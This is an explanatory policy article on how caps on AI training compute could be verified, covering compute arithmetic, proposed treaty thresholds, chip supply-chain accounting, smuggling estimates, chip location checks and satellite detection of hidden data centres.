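# How a limit on AI computing power could be verified, and what each source of evidence misses

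## What does a compute limit restrict, and what would a verifier have to observe?

A compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system, or how much computing hardware anyone may hold outside supervision. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps, mostly as parts of international agreements that would slow or halt development of the most powerful AI. Any cap needs a verifier to check compliance. The party being checked is called the prover, and it may be a company or, if the cap comes from a treaty, a whole state. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to what another has done, and adds that verification of AI should not reveal the prover's secrets.

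A verifier has to infer compliance with a compute cap from chip sales, buildings, electricity use, paperwork and the AI systems that eventually appear, because no instrument measures it directly. Each of these sources is incomplete.

### Computation, chips and training

"Compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. It is the easiest of the three to regulate. Anyone can copy data and code, but chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make, and a large training run needs thousands of them in one place.

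Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question, and it doesn't change the parameters.

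The unit for counting all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, with "per second" added, is a speed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission, give the usual rule of thumb for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

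training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. Inference needs only the forward part, but the arithmetic is otherwise much the same and runs on the same chips, so a limit on training is much harder to check than a limit on hardware.

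People can also disagree about what belongs in the total. Erben and colleagues recommend counting every computation that contributes directly to the parameters of the released model, and leaving out abandoned experiments. For example, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go from games against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10^11. They would count the search, although it resembles inference, because the training could not have happened without it. A developer who counted only the learning step would report less than one five-hundredth of the true figure. Text that one model writes for another to learn from is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because other projects can reuse it, but a recital of the EU's AI Act lists it among the methods that improve a model before release. If a cap does not specify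 whether to count such computations, the verifier has no definite number to check.

### Limits on runs, limits on hardware

A cap can apply to a single training run, measured in FLOP, or to the hardware that someone holds, measured in FLOP/s or number of chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) accordingly distinguishes unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres. The distinction matters in practice because chips look the same after a run as they did before it, whereas a data centre is still there to inspect a month later.

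Some proposals use both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs of 10^22 FLOP or more. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware that computes as fast as one H100. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

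Other authors would set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four concentrate on verification methods and name no threshold. The other four, all from 2025, are the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

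| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on capacity above | Licensing or monitoring from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | – | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

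The strictest proposed ban applies at a compute threshold 1,000 times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Training either model would be illegal under the strictest proposal and would not need a licence under the loosest two. The strict treaty's limit is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve.

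Unlike the bans beside it, the rule in the table's last column allows training above the threshold, and existing law is similar. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train the model, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 likewise required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A company can lawfully continue past a reporting threshold, so it has only modest reasons to hide. Under a ban it could continue only in secret, so a verifier should expect much more effort at concealment.

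Pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI progress, became a prominent political question in September 2026, when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. Other industry leaders also called for pacing. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, President Trump has pushed back and many fear losing ground to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on compute as a typical form that pacing could take.

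As of early December 2026, no binding compute cap appears to be in force anywhere. Export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips, but not how much a lawful owner may compute. The White House accord that six large AI companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and its four layers of controls and audits include no limit on computation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until new safety rules exist, but it faced long odds in the outgoing Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but the president can still veto a strong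 AI law, and 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* rates the chance of overriding him as poor at today's level of concern. Not everyone who wants to slow down supports a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and asks instead for testing, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

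### From operations to chips and megawatts

A verifier cannot see 10^25 operations, but it may be able to see the chips and the power supply behind them. The conversion takes four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak speed that a run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The calculations from here on use an assumed peak of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 and an assumed utilisation of 40%, so each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so one H100 delivers roughly 10^21 FLOP in a month, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about a month.

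Electricity use rises with the number of chips. An H100 alone draws up to about 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling bring the total to 1 kilowatt or more per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts (MW).

| Training run | H100s and time | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 for one month | about 1 MW or more |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 for one month | about 10 MW or more |
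| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for one month | about 100 MW or more |
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 for ten months | about 100 MW or more |

These are round numbers and could easily be off by a factor of two. Halving numerical precision (the number of bits a chip uses for each number) typically doubles the operations per second, as Erben and colleagues point out. A developer who can train in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic may therefore need only 5,000 chips where the table lists 10,000. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would reduce the 10,000 to 8,000.

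Time makes a bigger difference than either. A longer run needs fewer chips, so a 10^25 FLOP run that takes a month on 10,000 chips could also be done in a year on about 800. This makes verification harder, because a violator who is willing to wait needs a much smaller building. But a run that takes five years will probably produce an obsolete model, since algorithms and chips will have improved in the meantime.

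The same arithmetic shows how long hardware of a given size would take to reach the proposed limits on training runs. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach the ban at 10^24. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold quite easily, but would remain well below the ban unless someone linked several of them. Aguirre's capacity limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals 100,000 H100s at peak speed, and a site that size would reach the proposed run limit of 10^27 FLOP in nine or ten months. *A Narrow Path* sets the same run limit but a capacity limit ten times lower. The largest permitted site would need about eight years for a forbidden run, so the hardware limit provides nearly all of the restriction.

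### Finding, tracking and checking chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to violate the limit must be under control. A verifier therefore has to find the chips that already exist, track new ones, and check what the known chips are doing.

The work of finding existing chips falls mostly at the start of an agreement. The prover reports its chips and sites to the verifier, and these become declared capacity. The verifier then has to look for undeclared capacity, which is anything the prover left out. The task is complete when no unknown facility is large enough to break the limit.

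New chips are easier to track, in principle, because so few factories can make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The verifier succeeds if every relevant new chip goes from the factory to a monitored site. Tracking them all would also simplify the search for old chips, because no one could add to a hidden stock and one thorough search at the start would be enough. If the tracking missed some chips, the verifier would have to keep searching.

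To check how chips are used, a verifier has to observe what happens inside declared sites. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, and the inspectors would first ask whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. This check matters because declared sites are large. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s and reports that all of them answer customers' questions. If a tenth of them spent one month on something else, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP without a secret building or smuggled chips. Covert compute, meaning computation that the prover does not report, can therefore take place at declared sites as well as undeclared ones.

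The type of limit determines which of these tasks a verifier must perform. A limit on capacity alone requires the verifier to find and track chips, but not to know what they compute. A limit on training runs requires all three tasks, because a run can take place on any chip, known or unknown. The 16-chip rule in the treaty by Scher and colleagues is best understood as a way to push hardware into places where inspectors can check its use.

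Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on controlling known facilities than on tracking chips or finding hidden facilities. They consider this lopsided, and the criticism seems right for low thresholds. A lower limit means that a verifier has to find smaller buildings, though it doesn't make any known chip harder to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden capacity to be the first of the three tasks to fail as the limit falls.

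### Observation channels and their blindness

An observation channel is a source of evidence about computing activity, such as a trade record or a power meter. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, all of them observation channels, and sort them by the cooperation they require. A state can use five of them without the other side's consent: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the other side to grant access. The last two methods are chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use. Both need the cooperation of hardware manufacturers, and some of the technology still needs development.

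These channels do not all help with the same task. Customs data can show that 5,000 chips entered a country and are missing from its declared sites, but not whether anyone has switched them on. An inspector who counts every chip in a server hall learns little about what the chips computed last month. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections would probably catch forbidden training runs only if the chips kept logs of their activity. They consider none of the ten methods foolproof and would combine several so that one covers the gaps of another, which works only where the gaps differ.

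One way to compare what channels miss is by their miss probability, the chance that a channel raises no alarm during a violation of a stated size and kind. If a ticket inspector boards one tram in five at random, the miss probability is 80% for a passenger who rides once without a ticket. For a passenger who does so on ten separate rides, it falls to about 11% (0.8^10). Because it accounts for how repeated violations raise the chance of detection, this measure suits channels that take samples, such as surprise inspections or re-execution (running a sample of the declared work again on hardware the verifier trusts, to see whether the results match).

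A miss probability means little without the rate of false alarms, which are alarms raised when the prover complies. A verifier that always raised an alarm would never miss a violation, but it would also accuse every prover that complied.

For other channels, the more useful number is the size of the largest violation that can stay hidden. A shopkeeper whose delivery records may be wrong by up to ten bottles a year cannot tell the theft of eight from a clerical error. Recounting the shelves does not help, because the uncertainty is in the records. Chip production and trade figures have the same limitation, as do power readings. A violation small enough to fall within their ordinary error will be missed every time.

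Whether a given blind spot matters depends on the cap. Satellite searches with public data become unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If that much computing power stayed hidden, it could deliver about 10^25 FLOP every month. That is enough for ten forbidden runs a month under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but a single forbidden run would take about eight years if the cap were 10^27 FLOP.

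## Can production and export records account for every AI chip?

Production and export records can account for most AI chips because so few companies make them, but the records miss enough chips to break any of the proposed caps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because distributed training is improving, which lets scattered sites work together. If someone spreads 10,000 chips over ten ordinary-looking buildings, a search for large buildings may fail, but the records will still show that the chips are unaccounted for.

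### From the wafer to the server hall

Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them on thin discs of silicon called wafers, using machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds those machines. In a step called packaging, TSMC then joins the pieces of silicon to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip fast enough to keep it running. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that no other company offers TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. Server makers such as Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers, which go, often through distributors, to the company that installs them.

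Each step leaves a record.

| Step | Who keeps the record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers finished | How many chips on each wafer work |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory sold | Whether the buyer has used it yet |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips | Who will end up with them |
| Server assembly | Supermicro and others | Serial numbers and invoices | Whether the buyer is the real user |
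| Export | Customs authorities | Value and stated destination | Where the goods go after arrival |
| Installation | Data-centre owner | Chips on site | Whether they stay there |

Because different companies keep these records, a verifier can compare them. Suppose a chip model needs eight memory stacks, the memory makers have sold eight million stacks for it, and TSMC reports 900,000 finished chips. The 800,000 stacks left over are enough for another 100,000 chips, so someone would have to show where those stacks are. The research organisation Epoch AI already does a rough version of this with public data. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the advanced silicon, memory and packaging that the leading chip designers use. Its *AI chip components documentation* explains how comparing these estimates with industry estimates of supply helps test Epoch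 AI's figures for chip sales.

Because there are few suppliers, Koopmanschap and Barten also propose a fallback of halting production at any factory that a verifier cannot track. They expect tracking of new chips to keep working even under a low cap, although violating a low cap takes fewer chips, which makes it easier to steal enough of them in transit.

### Balancing the books

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with uranium and plutonium. They use material-balance accounting, in which they compare the material that should be present with the material they find. For chips, the calculation is:

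unexplained remainder = opening stock + production − scrapped chips − chips counted

A balance for a single country would also add imports and subtract exports. If the records were perfect and nobody had hidden anything, the remainder would be zero. In practice the remainder has some error, so a small violation can go undetected.

If production and export records missed 1% of a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would be unaccounted for. At 10^21 FLOP per H100 per month, these could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP a month. They would reach the loosest of the proposed limits, 10^27 FLOP, in about five months and the strictest, 10^24 FLOP, in about three and a half hours.

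The verifier also has to avoid false alarms, so the amount that can stay hidden is larger than the error. Suppose the 200,000 is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve. To keep false alarms to 5%, the verifier has to ignore any remainder below about 330,000 (1.65 standard deviations). A prover that hides 200,000 H100-equivalents will escape detection about 74% of the time. The verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation only if it reaches about 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in six weeks.

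Better factory records would do little to reduce the uncertainty in a chip count, because nearly all of it comes from the opening stock. Suppose the verifier knows the opening stock to within 200,000 chips, a year's production to within 10,000 and the number of scrapped chips to within 25,000. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, for a total of about 201,800. Perfect production records would reduce that only to about 201,600. Later balances will not correct an error in the opening stock. If a prover leaves a warehouse of chips out of its first declaration and the verifier accepts that declaration as the starting point, every later balance can still come out at zero.

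Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas inspectors have to measure plutonium in solution, and every measurement is slightly off. A verifier with full access to the factories could in principle compile an exact list of chips, so 1% is an illustration and not a physical limit. But errors in a list come from missing or false entries, which a prover can choose, so they need not follow a bell curve and don't average out.

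Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but that Nvidia's inspection of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, is far too large to be a clerical error. These figures don't show where those chips were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none had gone to China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and maintains that it complies with export controls.

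### How many chips have a known owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the best public attempt to account for AI chips worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten take a total of 20.2 million chips from it, of which 15.7 million have an identified owner, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because a correction that Epoch AI (2026) published in April equated one million H100-equivalents with about 5% of the total. The number of physical chips differs because a recent Nvidia chip counts as more than one H100 and older chips count as less.

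Epoch AI divides the chip companies' revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, then allocates those chips to buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share at 21% and checks this against Microsoft's reported capital spending. It estimates xAI's chips from the capacity of the company's data centres. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners for whom no comprehensive breakdown exists, including dozens of small cloud companies.

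To calculate error ranges, Epoch AI runs its model thousands of times with different plausible inputs, then reports the median and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its estimate for CoreWeave at the end of 2025 is 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 811,000 to 866,000. That range is 55,000 wide even though CoreWeave, a cloud company, publishes unusually detailed figures. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which cover particular chips and periods, span a factor of about two. Accuracy within 1% would therefore require company records that outside researchers don't have.

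Ordinary mistakes can also be large. The April correction was needed because Epoch AI had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which added a million H100-equivalents that did not exist. Under a treaty, an error of that size could lead to a false accusation.

The figures also exclude chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold or delivered. Its inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. After a sale, a chip may spend weeks or months with a server maker or in storage before anyone installs it. A verifier would have to track it during that time, because a missing chip and a delayed chip look the same in the accounts.

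The figure of 20.2 million is for the stock at about the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped about two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A 1% error would then be 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP run in two months. A fixed cap therefore becomes harder to verify each year unless accounting improves as fast as the stock grows.

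Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so audits of five companies would cover most of it. But knowing who owns the chips does not establish where they are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* maps 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity as of September 2026, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Ownership also does not establish who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Chinese companies have rented computing power in Southeast Asia, where the US Commerce Department said in November that it would restrict chip shipments, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

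Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in a month. This upper limit depends on the known owners still having their chips, which evidence of smuggling calls into question.

### Smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling since then is the best available evidence of how many chips can get past trade controls. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from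 a handful of chips to 10,000.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI assumes that none came from CoreWeave, xAI or the five giants.

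Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legal supply chains. Indictments and news investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 90% of that total, so one more discovery of that size could change it substantially. Epoch AI then has to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If every allegation were true, the known cases would imply about 3 million smuggled H100-equivalents at a 10% discovery rate and 375,000 at 80%. After discounting for false allegations, the median estimate from this method is 530,000.

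The other method starts with sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results are reasonably close, which is some evidence that the order of magnitude is right, though they are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The agreement with earlier estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Epoch AI's sales method and a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 both draw on the CNAS model, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three.

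Customs records can also point to smuggling, because a shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' statistics. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, that would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods only pass through a port, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

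The sales and customs evidence might both be weaker under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and importers have less reason to falsify customs papers. If China had agreed to a compute cap, these sellers and importers would have to hide their trade from their own government or work for it.

Prosecutions have covered only some of the smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions the November 2025 indictment of three Chinese nationals for alleged smuggling through Thailand and Malaysia, and charges in March 2026 against three people over chips worth billions of dollars. In the Supermicro case, the largest so far, the Justice Department accuses several employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of these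 servers to China, all from April and May 2025. By the time the case became public in 2026, the chips could have been in use for most of a year.

### Gaps that trade records cannot close

The accounts omit some older chips. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for about 84% of all chips ever sold, so older chips add little to the world total. They matter more under a strict cap. By Epoch AI's conversion, about 3,200 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 1,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Old records can also be unclear. CoreWeave reported 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, but Epoch AI leaves them out because it can't establish which models they were or how many remain in service.

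A verifier would also have to account for scrapped chips. Epoch AI ignores retired chips, which is reasonable for an estimate of a fast-growing total. A verifier who did the same would expect too many chips and raise false alarms about compliant provers. But if the verifier accepted every report of scrapped chips, a prover could hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped. Twenty thousand A100s hidden this way could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks. To prevent this, the verifier would need to watch the chips being destroyed or collect the remains.

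A state that makes its own chips is harder to verify because it controls the factory's records as well as the chips. At present this mainly concerns China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. Even these percentages are large quantities. Epoch AI's figures for Oracle imply that Nvidia sold roughly seven million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and 4% of that would be about 270,000. Inspectors would therefore have to enter Chinese chip factories, or at least track the machines and memory that the factories buy. Koopmanschap and Barten think an entirely secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need.

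The list of chips to track also leaves some out. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer gaming cards, and Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers. Gaming cards generally don't use high-bandwidth memory or TSMC's advanced packaging, so the cross-checks above wouldn't catch them. Linking thousands of them for training is inefficient, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to get easier with methods that need less communication between chips. If a card did a tenth of an H100's useful work, 10,000 cards could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. Tracking every gaming card sold would be extremely intrusive, so anyone setting a very low cap probably has to accept this gap.

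### Locating a chip by signal delay

Most of these records show where a chip was when somebody last wrote it down. Location verification would let a verifier check again later, without a visit. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic signature that identifies it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

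maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it. At the speed of light, a signal could travel 1,500 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. The chip is usually much closer than 1,500 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and the chip needs time to answer.

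A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, so the method is good at confirming that a chip is roughly where it should be but poor at finding a missing one. An offline chip doesn't reply at all, and it might be in a smuggler's data centre, in storage or broken. If a chip stopped replying for a long time, the verifier would have to treat that as a reason to inspect, and accept some false alarms.

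Scher and Thiergart identify the chip's private key, the secret number behind its signature, as the main security problem. Anyone who extracted the key could use it in another device near the landmark server to impersonate the chip. They think current chips probably need better protection against tampering before such a system could be reliable. Inspectors could instead count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would need no new technology, but it would need much more access.

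Distance is also a crude measure for verifying a compute cap. A chip that replies within one millisecond could be up to 150 kilometres away, so it could have moved from a declared site to a secret one nearby. Nor can distance reveal whether a chip that has never moved is training a forbidden model.

Location checks may soon become US law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips before companies export them or transfer them within a foreign country, and would require companies to notify the government of suspected diversion. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept signal-delay checks, periodic on-site audits or, in some cases, certification by a US-based company that all its chips are accounted for. These options would give a verifier very different evidence,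 and the reliability of a certificate would depend on the company that signs it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected that the requirements were untested and might prove unworkable. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could comply. The Standard reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its own tracking technology.

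The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March by 42 votes to 0. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December congressional leaders obtained the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

The Act would enforce export controls, so it would cover only part of what a compute cap needs. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where the export requirement wouldn't apply. The Act also provides no way to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require every advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

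## Can a hidden data centre be found from outside?

A verifier has a good chance of finding a hidden data centre from outside if it holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, and almost no chance if it holds 100. Chips that disappear from trade records still need a building, electricity, cooling, and people to install and repair them, all of which leave traces. A smaller site leaves fewer traces, and a state trying to hide one can suppress some of them.

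Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how far down in size three physical search methods keep working. The sizes below are in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | What the host state must grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works in part | Fails | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | Works | Works in part | Works in part | Fails | Cooperation from its utilities |
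| Any of the three, if the prover conceals the site | Works in part | Fails | Fails | Fails | As above |

The last row is the least certain because there is little research on concealment, but it matters most for a compute cap because a violator would presumably try to hide. A concealed site with 100,000 H100s could exceed even the loosest proposed cap within a year, so these methods are not dependable under any of the caps. For the strictest cap, 1,000 H100s are enough to exceed it, and satellites would probably miss a site of that size even if nobody had tried to hide it.

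A state hiding a data centre can also close its airspace and withhold its electricity records, which would leave satellites as the only one of the three methods still available.

### What a satellite can recognise

From above, a data centre is a large, flat-roofed building that could be mistaken for a warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the organisation catalogues AI data centres, lists three features that together identify one: cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size usually has only lorries and loading areas around its edges.

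Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to recognise this equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Commercial imagery costs between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price. A state could afford that, but it would find it harder to tell data centres from everything else in the images.

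Other sensors can detect some of what ordinary photographs miss. Radar satellites send out their own microwaves, so they work at night and through cloud. Thermal cameras measure heat, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stand out because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day, while most buildings warm up and cool down. SatVu, a commercial imaging company, launched a thermal satellite in March 2026 that can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres, fine enough to separate one building from the next. The Federation of American Scientists leaves testing thermal and radar imaging on data centres to future research, so there is little public evidence of how well either would work in a search.

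### Why small sites blend in

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site that draws 10 MW has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. At that size, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, operators typically use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this equipment only makes economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. The data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, so the equipment also looks out of place beside it. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Three per cent of a million buildings is still 30,000, so a tower alone doesn't identify a data centre, but an array large enough for 10 MW beside such a small building is much more unusual.

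A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, usually has an air-cooled chiller, a long box with fans that sits on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too. Central chillers serve only 3% of US commercial buildings, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs a few ordinary commercial air-conditioning units. Packaged units like these cool 43% of US commercial buildings, so they would not identify the site as a data centre even in aircraft images, which can be sharper than satellite images.

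The main evidence for placing the limit at 10 MW comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It labels sites in satellite images as data centres or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

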